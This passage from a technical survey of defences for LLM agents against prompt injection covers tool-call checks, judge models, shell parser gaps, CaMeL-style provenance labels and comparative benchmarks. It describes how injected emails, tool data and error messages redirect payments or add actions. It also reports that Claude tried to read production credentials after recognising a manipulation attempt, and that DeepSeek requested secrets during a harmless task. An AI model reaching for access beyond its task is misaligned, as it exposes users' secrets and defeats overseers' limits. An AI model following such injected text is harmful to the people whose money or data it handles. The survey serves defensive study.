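The judge's scores were also less decisive than the headline result suggests. The researchers recommend rejecting a plan automatically if the judge puts the probability that it is unsafe above 0.85, and sending borderline cases to a person. Only four of the ten confirmed attacks scored above 0.85, and two scored 0.12 and 0.23.

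### Checking the call, its arguments and the plan

For the accounts assistant, most of the checking can be ordinary code that never reads the model's explanation.

| What to check | Question about the October payment | Who can answer |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | Does this task need the payment tool at all? | Code, from a list of tools for each kind of task |
| The arguments | Do the payee, account and amount match the purchase order and the approved record? | Code, from company records |
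| The plan so far | Do this payment and the earlier ones together break a company limit? | Code, from the log of calls |
| The purpose | Did the employee ask for this, and is there a business reason for it? | A person, or a model as judge |

The check has to compare the tool call with both the user's request and company policy. In the scenarios by Ahad and colleagues, the request itself led to the violation, and AlignmentCheck, which compares actions with the user's goal, approved every step.

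Many agents never write a complete plan, because they choose each call after seeing the result of the last one. The software can then check the proposed call together with those already in the log. Suppose company policy requires a manager's approval before the firm pays any supplier more than €5,000 in a week. Two payments of €4,900 would each pass a limit on single payments. The software should instead allow a new payment $a$ without approval only if

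$$a + \sum_{i \in W} a_i \leq 5000$$

where $W$ is the set of payments to the same supplier in the past seven days. This catches the second payment but can't recall the first, so an agent that can write its plan in advance should do so.

Cartagena and Teixeira tested the simplest kind of rule, which examines one call at a time. Their software blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from tool results. With the neutral prompt, the share of runs in which a model both attempted a forbidden call and included personal data in its reply fell by 6 to 31 percentage points. GLM-4.7's share fell the most, but it had started so high that roughly a third of its runs still included both.

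The rules didn't make models noticeably less likely to try, although the study could have missed a change of less than about 10 percentage points. One of Claude's runs shows why a developer shouldn't rely on the model to hold back. Claude recognised that the request was an attempt to manipulate it and decided not to comply. It then tried to read four production credentials anyway, reasoning that the tools' access controls would stop it if necessary. The rules did block the calls, but nothing would have blocked them in an agent without such controls.

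Rules also stop some calls during legitimate work. Of 3,887 runs with permitted requests, 3.8% included a call that the code classified as forbidden. DeepSeek made most of these calls. When asked to check one logging setting, it found the answer and then requested the entire configuration, including secrets. The user's request was harmless, but the code correctly classified the call as forbidden.

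### When the judge is a model

Code can't always determine whether a tool call serves the user's purpose, so many designs use a second model to judge it. These judges can miss risky calls and flag harmless ones. In the study by Ahad and colleagues, the second policy judge flagged all 14 risky plans but also 5 of 14 compliant versions. Prompt Guard, which is built to detect injected instructions, flagged 11 of the risky plans and all eight harmless ones, so its warnings didn't help separate the two.

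Even a fairly accurate judge produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent, and a judge catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will flag nine fraudulent payments and about 500 genuine ones.

High agreement in a study doesn't guarantee good decisions on other data. Cartagena and Teixeira used GPT-5.2 to check their pattern matcher for refusals, and the two agreed 97.1% of the time. But recognising a refusal is much easier than deciding whether a payment is justified. Rosa and colleagues used a model to judge planning problems and disagreed with almost half of its verdicts.

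A model is a poor judge of its own output. The planner in the fragmentation study flagged none of its 14 plans when asked to assess them. A judge from a different model family is less likely to share the planner's mistakes, but the same misleading email can still fool both.

The judge should receive the employee's request, the exact call, the relevant policy and facts that code has looked up, such as how long the company has used a bank account. It shouldn't receive the agent's explanation or the email unless the decision depends on them. Without the invoice, however, the judge can't check whether the account number came from it. Provenance labels can provide this information without showing the judge any of the attacker's text.

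The judge should also be able to block a call, but not to approve one that the rules forbid. The fixed limits then still apply if the judge wrongly approves a call, and if it wrongly objects, the payment is only delayed until someone has looked at it. That person should see the payee, account and amount from the call itself, not the judge's summary of it.

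## Running the same command that was checked

A payment call has a few fields that code can compare with company records. A coding agent's call often has only one, a line of text for a shell to run. A checker has to work out which programs that text would start, and with what arguments. If it approves, the agent's software usually passes the original text to the shell, which works all of this out again by its own rules. For a command $s$, checker $C$ and shell $S$,

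$$\text{approved: } R_C(s) \qquad \text{executed: } R_S(s)$$

The approval covers only the command as the checker parsed it. If the shell parses it differently, nobody has approved what runs. This is a parser differential, like the one in Android's app packages. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) found such disagreements in deployed coding agents.

An extra round of shell parsing can break a command even without an attacker. *QuoteBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models 56 small tasks, such as writing an exact piece of text to a file, and checked the results. It then ran the same commands through one additional shell parser, as can happen when an agent sends a command to a remote machine or a container. Success rates fell by 55.4 to 73.2 percentage points across eight model configurations. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate fell from 94.6% to 30.4%. It recovered to 91.1% when the model was told about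 the extra parser and allowed to write new commands, but two of the eight configurations didn't improve.

ShellCheck, which looks for mistakes in shell commands, flagged only about a third of the commands that failed because of the extra parser, since each command was correct as written.

### How databases solved the problem

Parameterised queries remove the second reading by sending a database the code and the values separately. According to OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, the developer has to define all the code, with a placeholder for each value, before passing in any values. If a visitor types SQL code where a name should go, the database searches for a customer with that text as their name. OWASP strongly discourages the older method of escaping special characters, because the rules differ between databases and escaping can't guarantee protection.

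Software can similarly start a program from a list of separate items. OpenStack's *Use subprocess securely* describes a function that tests the connection to a server at an address supplied by a user. The unsafe version joins the address to the rest of the command and gives the resulting string to a shell, which may interpret part of the address as another command. The safe version passes the operating system a list of four items: the program's name, two items that set the number of tests, and the address, which remains a single item whatever it contains.

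Parameterised queries have two limits that also apply to commands. A placeholder can hold a value but not a table name or a sort order, so OWASP recommends choosing those from a fixed list. A value can also be valid but unauthorised, such as another customer's ID, so the database account needs restricted rights as well. Passing a command's arguments as a list prevents the shell from misreading them, but the program still interprets each argument by its own rules. For example, programs usually treat an argument that begins with a hyphen as an option that changes what they do.

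A coding agent is harder to protect than a database query because the model writes the whole command, including the parts a developer would normally set in advance. An agent that needs only a few operations, such as the accounts assistant, can use tools with typed fields instead of a shell.

### Compiling the command once

In *ParseGap*, Li proposes ShellPlan, a defence for agents that do need to write shell commands. For example, when an agent writes `ls -l reports` to list the contents of the `reports` folder, ShellPlan translates the command into a plan, checks the plan and runs that same plan.

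| Step | What happens to the listing | When ShellPlan stops |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only a restricted part of the shell's language | The command contains one program name and two ordinary words, so it qualifies | The command uses an unsupported feature, such as changing the current directory |
| Compile the command into a typed plan | The plan records the program `ls`, the arguments `-l` and `reports`, and no redirection to a file | The compiler can't produce a complete plan |
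| Check the plan against a list of permitted uses | The policy permits `ls`, this option and this kind of argument | The program, an option or the number of arguments isn't on the list |
| Run the plan without a shell | The operating system starts `ls` with exactly those two arguments | A repeated check just before the program starts fails |

When ShellPlan can't approve a command, it refers the command to the developer. Each simple command in a plan has the form

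$$c = \langle A, w_0 w_1 \cdots w_n, R \rangle$$

where $A$ holds temporary settings, $w_0$ is the program, the other words are its arguments, and $R$ lists any files that supply its input or receive its output. A plan can also connect several simple commands, for instance by sending one program's output to the next.

ShellPlan has to check some arguments twice because their final values aren't available when it compiles the command. If the agent writes `ls *`, the star stands for every file name in the folder, so `ls` would treat a file named `-l` as an option. That is harmless with `ls`, but another program might have an option that writes a file. ShellPlan therefore expands the star itself and checks the resulting arguments before it starts the program.

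The defence depends on the list of permitted uses. Li tested 55 cases in which a program normally used for reading would write a file or start another program. An early version of ShellPlan without the list allowed 32 of them, and the final version allowed none. The list covers 20 common programs. For Git, it permits only read-only operations, and ShellPlan also checks the repository's settings because they can make Git start other programs.

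Approval doesn't change the operating system's restrictions either. If the agent runs in a sandbox, an approved command stays in it.

### What ShellPlan blocked and what it cost

Li tested ten models on nine attack tasks and ten ordinary ones. Nobody was available to approve the commands that ShellPlan referred to the developer, so the model had to find another way or fail. The table compares results with ShellPlan, with no defence, and with a second model that judged each command remotely.

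| | No defence | Model as judge | ShellPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 62 of 90 | 6 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Standard development tasks completed | 53 of 60 | 50 of 60 | 49 of 60 |
| Tasks that asked for unsupported shell features | 40 of 40 | 37 of 40 | 25 of 40 |
| All ordinary tasks completed | 93 of 100 | 87 of 100 | 74 of 100 |
| Median delay per task | None | 6,062 ms | 1.28 ms |

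Zero hits in 90 attempts is a strong result, although it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

Of the 19 ordinary tasks lost, 15 came from prompts that deliberately requested features ShellPlan doesn't support. The difference on standard tasks was four, which could be chance. The loss also varied by model. Six frontier models completed 56 of their 60 ordinary tasks with ShellPlan, including all 36 standard ones, but four smaller models completed 18 of 40, down from 33 without it. The stronger models were better at rewriting a command after ShellPlan refused it.

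ShellPlan's coverage was lower on records of real agents at work. On bug-fixing sessions from SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark, it accepted 343 of 456 read-only steps (75.2%). On sessions from OpenHands, it accepted none of 108, because every command began by changing the current directory. Agents do this often enough that a developer should check an agent's logs before adopting ShellPlan. Li suggests having the compiler track the current directory, but the tested version doesn't do this.

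The model writes commands for Bash, so removing the shell also creates a risk that ShellPlan will produce a different result. The results matched in all 343 comparisons on the bug-fixing sessions. In a separate collection of commands, ShellPlan printed an empty value for one command where Bash would have printed "hello world". An error like this can't start an unapproved program, but it can give the agent false information.

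### What the proof covers

Li proves that ShellPlan runs only what it has checked. If it rejects a plan, no part of the command runs. If it accepts one, every program it starts directly is either a command in the plan that passed its checks or one of a few fixed, read-only tests that ShellPlan uses for checking. It never passes any of the original text to a shell.

The argument is by induction on the size of the plan. ShellPlan can start a program from a simple command at only one point, after the checks. A larger plan consists of smaller plans, so if the rule holds for those, it holds for the larger one.

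A second proof limits which files a plan can write and which programs it can start indirectly. This needs two assumptions:

- The host's settings and the programs installed outside the project folder are trustworthy. An attacker may control files inside the project and text that the agent reads.
- Each program on the permitted list behaves as its entry describes.

Li tested part of the second assumption by running 1,213 program options to see whether each treated the next word as its value. An earlier round had found nine errors, but in this round every option matched the list. An update could still change a program's behaviour, so the list needs retesting after updates.

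The second proof doesn't apply to programs outside the list. Many of these, such as pytest, are central to a developer's work. Pytest runs a project's tests and therefore its code. When Li's policy allowed pytest, 44 of 398 accepted commands had effects that the policy prohibited, and pytest caused all of them. Such programs need a sandbox, because checking their arguments doesn't reveal what the project's code will do.

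Neither proof protects secrets. An approved program may read a file outside the project, and Li's threat model excludes that kind of leak. The proofs also don't show that the user wanted the command, which is left to the checks on purpose and policy.

*ParseGap* is a preprint by a single author, Li, who designed both ShellPlan and most of the attack tests. The bug-fixing sessions came from elsewhere, and Li chose how to analyse them before running the test, but they mainly covered ordinary work. Li plans to release the code and full proofs later, so outsiders can't check either yet. A proof about a design also doesn't rule out programming errors. Li's reviews found 14 security flaws in two earlier versions, and the tested version still has a known gap in how it protects Git's internal files when a policy allows writing.

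### Standardising the command before judging it

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, take a different approach that accepts a wider range of commands. CARE first rewrites the command in a standard form, removing wrappers and decoding disguised text. It then works out which files and folders the command would affect. Four scores, each from 0 to 1, rate the kind of operation, the sensitivity of its targets, any match with known attack patterns, and suspicious structure. The total is

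$$0.3\,s_{\text{operation}} + 0.3\,s_{\text{target}} + 0.3\,s_{\text{pattern}} + 0.1\,s_{\text{structure}}$$

CARE allows a command with a total below 0.15 and blocks one that reaches 0.35. Between those values, it blocks the command if one piece of evidence is particularly strong, and otherwise asks a language model. Listing `reports` would score low on every measure and run immediately. Writing to a system folder would score much higher, even with an ordinary program.

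In a test of 549 commands, CARE sent only 23 to the model.

| | With the model | Fixed rules only |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands detected, out of 220 | 75.91% | 75.91% |
| Safe commands blocked, out of 329 | 0.91% | 1.82% |
| F1 score, which combines detection with the accuracy of warnings | 85.64% | 84.99% |
| Mean delay | 2.32 ms | 0.34 ms |

The model's only contribution was to release three safe commands that the fixed rules had blocked, a difference small enough to be chance. It did worse on 600 commands that a copy of the same model had written in response to malicious requests. Of these, 74.83% ran successfully without any defence, 37.33% with the fixed rules alone, and 52.50% with the model's judgement added. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model was too lenient because the commands came from a copy of itself. The fixed rules alone are safer for commands that may come from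 an attack.

CARE interferes less with ordinary work than ShellPlan does. In a benchmark of 300 shell tasks, CARE blocked one command, and the completion rate was 57.00%, compared with 57.33% without it. The two defences were evaluated with different tests, so their attack figures aren't comparable.

Their designs differ more fundamentally. CARE checks the standardised command $N(s)$, but the shell receives the original $s$:

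$$\text{checked: } R_C(N(s)) \qquad \text{executed: } R_S(s)$$

Standardising a command can reveal a disguise, but the shell still interprets the command separately. If CARE decodes it differently from the shell, the command it approves isn't the one that runs. CARE also allows a command when it finds little evidence against it, whereas ShellPlan requires a matching entry on its list. This helps explain why CARE accepts more unfamiliar commands and misses about a quarter of the dangerous ones.

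A developer could run supported commands through ShellPlan and use CARE to screen the rest before they run in a sandbox. Nobody seems to have tested this combination, and the commands screened by CARE would still have the original gap.

### What an approval prompt should show

When software refers an action to a person, the screen is one more place where what someone approves can differ from what runs, as in the tests by Choi and colleagues. A good prompt shows the resolved action, its exact target and the source of each value. For the October invoice, it might look like this:

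| | What the employee sees | Where the value came from |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Send one bank transfer | Payment call |
| Payee | Norvik Ltd, P-0417 | Purchase order |
| Account | The full number, ending in 4402 | Payee record approved by accounts staff |
| Amount | €1,250.00 | Emailed invoice; matches the purchase order |

If the account number had come from the body of an email, the last column would show that, and the employee would have a reason to call Norvik. Code should fill in that column from records kept outside the model, because the model may be wrong about where a value came from.

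For a shell command, the software should produce the prompt from the compiled plan. It can use a fixed template to write "List the contents of" followed by the folder's full path. It should also mark invisible or look-alike characters and show each argument on a separate line, so the reader can see where one ends and the next begins. The model's explanation can appear below, labelled as such, but it can't replace the plan.

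The approval then has to apply only to what the person saw. *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) describes a system in which an approval creates a single-use credential. The credential covers the operation, the complete list of arguments, the paths and the content. It also records the operating system's identifiers for the files, so swapping in another file under the same name invalidates the credential. The software has to ask again after any change.

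When Jing blocks an action, it also gives a reason the operator can act on. A message such as "this account number differs from the one staff approved" helps an employee see what to check, unlike "blocked by policy". If the employee confirms the number and approves the payment, the assistant receives a one-time credential to send it. A second transfer, or the same transfer to a different account, needs a new approval.

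## Limiting what untrusted text can decide

The software has to record an account number's source before an approval prompt can show that the number came from an email. The software can also use that record to block the payment, even if the model misread the email and the employee didn't notice.

The designs in this section assume that the model will sometimes misread text, and they limit what a misreading can change. Some use the user's request to fix the sequence of tool calls before the agent reads any untrusted text. Others label each value with its source and block a tool call if any of its arguments came from a disallowed source.

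### Fixing the steps before reading

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend restricting agents so that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text can't trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six ways to do this.

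| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker's text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a list of preset actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if the text arrives in a result |
| Plan then execute | The model lists its tool calls before reading any results | The contents and arguments of the planned calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about that document |
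| Dual LLM | A planning model handles values by name only, and a model without tools reads the text | The values that the reading model extracts |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a program, and ordinary software runs it | The values, and which of the program's branches runs |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | The action that the prompt requests |

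With a fixed plan, an email can't add a payment. If the plan says to find Norvik's October invoice and pay it once, the software has no step for a second payment. But the email can still supply a false account number for the planned payment.

*Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a failure of this kind in IsolateGPT, where one model plans and others carry out the steps. The user asked the agent to refund 10.00 that a friend had just sent. The plan was to look up recent transactions and then send money. An instruction hidden in the transaction data led the agent to send 100.00 to the attacker. The software allowed the transfer because sending money was the next step in the plan, and nothing checked the recipient.

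### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), combines a fixed program with provenance labels. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a follow-up, describes its parts. For the October invoice, they would work like this:

1. A planning model receives the employee's request, but no emails, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
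2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from an email, the interpreter sends the email to a reading model that has no tools. It stores the answer in a variable, and the planning model doesn't see it.
4. The interpreter labels each variable with its sources and the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a Python function that can examine the labels on the arguments.

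A careless planning model might write this program:

```
email   = find_email("Norvik", "October invoice")
amount  = read("total due", email)
account = read("bank account number", email)
pay(account, amount)
```

An email that orders a second payment has no effect, because the reading model can't call tools and the program contains only one payment. A false account number does get through to the last line. To stop it there, the interpreter needs its label. Let $S(v)$ be the set of sources that contributed to a value $v$. When the program computes $v$ from other values, their sources combine:

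$$S(v) = S(v_1) \cup \dots \cup S(v_n)$$

The company's policy for the payment tool could then require

$$S(\text{account}) \subseteq \{\text{payee register}\}$$

Here $S(\text{account})$ contains the email, so the interpreter refuses the payment. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models CaMeL mathematically and gives a similar example in which a recipient's address extracted from an email stays untrusted wherever the program passes it.

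The label has no effect unless a policy uses it. A policy that bans every value from an email is too strict, because the amount of a payment has to come from the invoice and the ban would block all genuine payments. A workable policy sets a separate rule for each argument.

| Argument | What the policy allows | Effect of a false email |
|---|---|---|
| Account number | Only a number from the payee register | The interpreter refuses the email's number |
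| Amount | An amount from an email, if code finds the same amount on the purchase order | The interpreter refuses an inflated amount |
| Payment reference | Text from any source | Norvik may receive a wrong invoice number |

Under this policy, the planning model has to replace the third line of its program with a lookup in the register, so the payment goes to the right account even if the email contains a false account number.

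### A false record in a trusted register

This policy doesn't help if a criminal has changed Norvik's bank account number through the supplier portal. The interpreter labels the new number "payee register" and allows the payment, because the label shows where the agent found the number but not who wrote it.

A more useful label lists the possible writers. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe labels of this kind. If $W(v)$ is the set of people who could have written $v$, the policy becomes

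$$W(\text{account}) \subseteq \{\text{accounts staff}\}$$

After the change through the portal, $W(\text{account})$ includes a portal user, so the assistant can't pay until staff have approved the number. This requires the register to store an author for each field. Even then, if an employee copies a number from a fraudulent email into the register, the employee becomes the number's recorded author and the policy will accept it. Costa and colleagues assume that the labels already exist or that software can infer them, so whoever runs the register has to get them right.

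In *VIGIL*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL against an attacker who controls something it trusts. CaMeL stopped every attack hidden in ordinary data such as emails. When the attacker could write tool descriptions and the tools' replies, 25.3% of attacks succeeded with Alibaba's Qwen3-max and 27.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The planning model needs the tool descriptions to write its program, so a false description can change the plan.

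### Branches and error messages

Untrusted text can also influence a program without supplying any of its values. Suppose the program initially sets `needs_review` to false and changes it to true if the reading model finds a new bank account in the email. The attacker words the email so that the reading model misses the new account. The program then skips the change, so `needs_review` stays false and keeps its trusted label, even though the email determined its value.

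*The LLMbda Calculus* points out that CaMeL's interpreter can miss dependencies like this one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to systems of several agents, acknowledges that its version has the same limitation. That version also lets untrusted data determine which branch of the program runs, which the paper calls branch steering. The attacker can't add a branch, so a developer can limit the harm by making sure every branch is acceptable even if an attacker chooses it.

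Untrusted text can also reach the planning model through error messages. When a program fails, CaMeL sends the error back so the model can fix its code. In one test by Ji and colleagues, the agent had to book a restaurant based on its ratings. The program tried to convert a rating into a number, but the text it was converting also contained a review with a hidden instruction to book a hotel. The conversion failed, and the error message included the review. The planning model then added the hotel booking to its corrected program.

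The interpreter could prevent this by reporting only the type of error and the line where it occurred. The attacker could still cause a failure, but couldn't write the message that the planning model reads.

### FIDES and selective hiding

The planner in FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, chooses each tool call after it receives the previous result, as an ordinary agent does, so it doesn't need a complete program in advance. The software hides any part of a result that is less trusted than what is already in the planner's context. For example, the planner might receive an email's date and a placeholder for its body. It can pass the placeholder to another tool without receiving the body itself.

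The technique is called information-flow control, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* traces it to work by Denning in 1976. In its simplest form, each value is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and anything computed from an untrusted value is untrusted. If $\ell_f$ is the label on the choice of tool and $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$ are the labels on its arguments, a strict policy allows a consequential call only if

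$$\ell_f \sqcup \ell_1 \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell_n = \text{T}$$

where $\sqcup$ gives the less trusted of two labels. A looser policy could let a message contain untrusted text as long as its recipient is trusted.

Confidentiality labels work similarly. If Ana and Ben may read one file, and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both.

Sometimes the planner has to know what an email contains before choosing the next step. It can then question an isolated model, and the software can restrict the answer to yes or no, as with masked web pages. Costa and colleagues reason that such a short answer is unlikely to carry an injected instruction. But it can be enough for a data injection. If the question is whether Norvik has confirmed its new bank account, a false "yes" could release the payment.

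The researchers tested FIDES with GPT-4o on the 97 tasks of AgentDojo. They left restricted answers out of this test because few tasks needed them. The table gives the share of tasks completed without an attack.

| Planner | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
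| FIDES, no policies | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Without policies, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary planner and 21 against FIDES, not counting cases the benchmark scored incorrectly. With policies, none succeeded against either.

The 8% advantage in task completion that the paper's summary reports for FIDES over a basic planner was measured with policies switched on for both. Averaged over the four settings, FIDES completed 50.0% of tasks with policies, and the basic planner completed 41.9%. Without policies, the basic planner completed 84.3%. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, was better at using the placeholders and doubled FIDES's lead over the basic planner to 16 points.

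The perfect security result also depends on how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A real developer has no list of future attacks, and an attack through a field wrongly marked as trusted would get past the policies.

### Reconstructing where a value came from

AgentArmor (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) leaves the ordinary agent in place and analyses its trace, the log of its prompts, tool calls and results, as if it were a program. It turns the trace into a graph whose edges show which items depended on others. A registry adds facts that the trace lacks, such as which files a tool creates. AgentArmor then assigns each item levels of trust and secrecy, carries these along the edges, and checks the result against its rules before a call runs. If the account number for a payment depends on a stranger's email,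 the number gets a low level of trust and AgentArmor blocks the payment.

CaMeL's interpreter can track the source of an account number because it put the number in the variable. In AgentArmor, the agent's model has read all the text and written the call itself, so the system can't determine the source for certain. It uses a second language model to infer which earlier texts each argument depended on. If the second model attributes the number to the payee register when it came from an email, the later checks use the wrong label. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee the second model's reasoning.

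On AgentDojo, AgentArmor lowered the attack success rate from 41% to 3%, while task completion in runs without an attack fell only from 73% to 72%. AgentArmor stops the whole run when it detects an attack, and with GPT-4o the agent completed 48% of tasks in the tests with attacks.

Most of the attacks that got past AgentArmor were in tasks where the user had told the agent to follow the instructions in a file. AgentArmor accepted any instructions the file contained. A stricter setting caught more of these attacks but also blocked legitimate tasks of the same type.

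### Verifying a step before committing to it

A fixed plan makes it hard for an agent to recover when a tool fails or returns something unexpected. VIGIL lets the agent try other plans but verifies each one before it has any real effect.

One model turns the user's request into constraints, such as a single payment to an existing supplier. Another rewrites tool descriptions and replies in neutral language, without orders or urgency. The agent then proposes several sequences of actions without carrying them out. For each sequence $\tau$, a verifying model checks whether it satisfies the constraints $C$ and whether the request $q$ requires it:

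$$V(\tau, C, q) = V_{\text{compliance}}(\tau, C) \wedge V_{\text{entailment}}(\tau, q)$$

If a sequence fails either check, the agent goes back and tries another. VIGIL also stores approved sequences, so later tasks take less work.

For the accounts assistant, a second payment would violate the constraints. A false account number is harder to catch because the employee did request a payment to Norvik. The verifier would need a constraint that the account number must match the register, which code could check more reliably than a model.

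Lin and colleagues compared VIGIL with CaMeL on 959 attacks through tool descriptions and replies, and on 949 attacks through ordinary data.

| | Qwen3-max: no defence | CaMeL | VIGIL | Gemini 2.5 Pro: no defence | CaMeL | VIGIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool attacks that succeeded | 73.8% | 25.3% | 8.1% | 58.9% | 27.8% | 12.0% |
| Data attacks that succeeded | 38.9% | 0% | 0.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 0.2% |
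| Tasks completed safely during tool attacks | 16.0% | 11.7% | 27.5% | 12.9% | 10.7% | 18.5% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 79.6% | 46.8% | 74.5% | 65.3% | 30.8% | 40.8% |

Compared with static defences such as CaMeL, VIGIL more than doubled task completion under attack for Qwen3-max but increased it by about 70% for Gemini, so the paper's claim that VIGIL more than doubles completion does not hold for Gemini. VIGIL also reduced Gemini's completion of ordinary tasks by more than a third.

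VIGIL's security depends heavily on the verifying model. In the test with Qwen3-max, removing the verifier raised the success rate of tool attacks from 8.1% to 45.1%. VIGIL may suit an agent that must choose among many unfamiliar tools, but it does not guarantee security. Its designers also built the benchmark.

### Eight configurations on the same tests

Ji and colleagues compared defences from several research groups under the same conditions. They classify the defences mainly by technique: detection, prompting, fine-tuning, system design, runtime checking or policy enforcement. They also record whether each defence acts before, during or after the model's output, whether it needs access to the model's internals, whether its decisions come from fixed rules or from a model, and whether people have to configure or supervise it.

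The table gives results with GPT-4o. Attack success is an average over three benchmarks, and the other columns come from AgentDojo runs without attacks.

| Defence | Technique | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed | Time, compared with no defence | Tokens, compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 23.7% | 80.4% | 1.0× | 1.0× |
| LlamaFirewall | Detection | 9.1% | 77.3% | 2.8× | 2.0× |
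| Tool Filter | Prompting | 4.6% | 70.1% | 0.9× | 0.7× |
| IsolateGPT | System design | 0.1% | 37.1% | 2.7× | 0.5× |
| CaMeL | System design | 4.8% | 59.8% | 3.5× | 0.6× |
| Task Shield | Runtime checking | 0.4% | 83.5% | 3.5× | 62.5× |
| MELON | Runtime checking | 2.7% | 72.1% | 2.8× | 6.7× |
| Progent, policies written by hand | Policy enforcement | 0% | 72.2% | 0.8× | 1.0× |
| Progent, policies written by a model | Policy enforcement | 4.6% | 77.3% | 3.3× | 1.1× |

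Task Shield combined low attack success with high task completion, but it used 62.5 times as many tokens because models check every tool call and result. Its apparent improvement over no defence is three tasks out of 97, which could be chance.

Progent's handwritten policies stopped every attack with almost no overhead, but the people who wrote them already knew a lot about the tests. When a model wrote the policies, it sometimes left gaps. In one case, the user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The policy restricted which file the agent could read but not who could receive the money, so text in the bill redirected the payment.

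Ji and colleagues tested CaMeL with the parts that people have to configure switched off, so its result needs to be interpreted with some care. What remained was largely a fixed plan with a separate reading model, without much of the protection that the Norvik example relies on. Most of CaMeL's failures came from a benchmark in which the attacker's tools resemble legitimate ones.

The comparison used standard attacks. Several of the defences weakened when the researchers tailored attacks to them, so a determined attacker could probably achieve higher success rates than those in the table.

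### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

CaMeL completed fewer tasks than an undefended agent in every independent test. The largest drop was 50 percentage points, which Choi and colleagues measured in strict mode. The table gives the other results.

| Test | No defence | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues, GPT-4o, manual parts switched off | 80.4% | 59.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | 73% | 48% |
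| Lin and colleagues, Qwen3-max | 79.6% | 46.8% |
| Lin and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.3% | 30.8% |

Much of the loss comes from tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent reads. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final response would work whatever the data is. "Pay Norvik's October invoice" is close to data-independent, since the agent always finds the invoice, looks up the payee and pays. "Deal with today's email" is data-dependent, because one message may need a payment and another a reply.

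By their count, 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks are data-dependent, compared with 43.8% of its banking tasks. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says. A policy that stops untrusted text from triggering payments has to block these tasks, because the software can't distinguish a landlord's genuine request from a forged one.

A planning model can allow for some variation by writing a loop that looks up each invoice's supplier and pays only if the purchase order matches, but it can't write steps for a situation it didn't expect. *SPA* (2026), a later defence for agents that keep working across several requests, describes a related problem with planners that first name an abstract tool, such as "currency converter", and then look for an installed one that fits. The plan can't run if no such tool exists or the user's request leaves out a necessary detail.

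### Policies and extra model calls

Somebody also has to write the policies. This is manageable for the accounts assistant, because only a few tools can do damage and the company already has rules about payments. It is harder for a general assistant, which may have hundreds of tools, and whether it should be allowed to email a document depends on who asked and what the document contains. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, so that software can check a plan before it runs, though people still have to decide what the rules should be. For example, a company could require that a purchase order lookup always comes before a payment.

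Using a separate model to read untrusted text adds delay. In tests by Ji and colleagues, CaMeL took 3.5 times as long as the undefended agent, although it used fewer tokens. FIDES needs another turn each time it queries the isolated model, and Costa and colleagues suggest combining several questions into one call.

A company can limit these drawbacks by applying the restrictions only where a mistake would be serious. The accounts assistant could use a fixed program and strict labels for every request that ends in a payment. It could summarise the inbox as an ordinary agent with no access to the payment tool or any tool that sends data out of the company. A false email could still make the summary wrong, so an employee shouldn't copy an account number from the summary into the payee register.

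## Testing an agent and reading the results

Published success rates were measured on other agents. The accounts assistant has its own PDF extractor, tools and payment policy, and any of them can introduce a weakness that no benchmark covers. Its developer has to test the assistant itself, on a copy that can't move real money.

### Building the copy

The copy should run the same model version, system prompt, extractor, parsers and checker as the live assistant. The developer replaces only the outside services, with a simulated mail server, payee database and bank. These record every request and reset to the same state before each run. All passwords and account numbers are fake, and the copy can reach only the model over the network.

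Results from a close simulation can carry over to the live system. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker of the same name that practised on a simulation of an agent running a vending machine in the company's office. The attacks it developed then worked on the real agent, which cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancelled another customer's order.

### Matched pairs

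A wrong payment doesn't prove that an attack worked, because the model might have made the same mistake with an ordinary invoice. The developer can check by running the agent on inputs that differ in only one respect, along with a control that lacks the suspect feature, and comparing the results.

| | First invoice | Matched invoice | Control | Right result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
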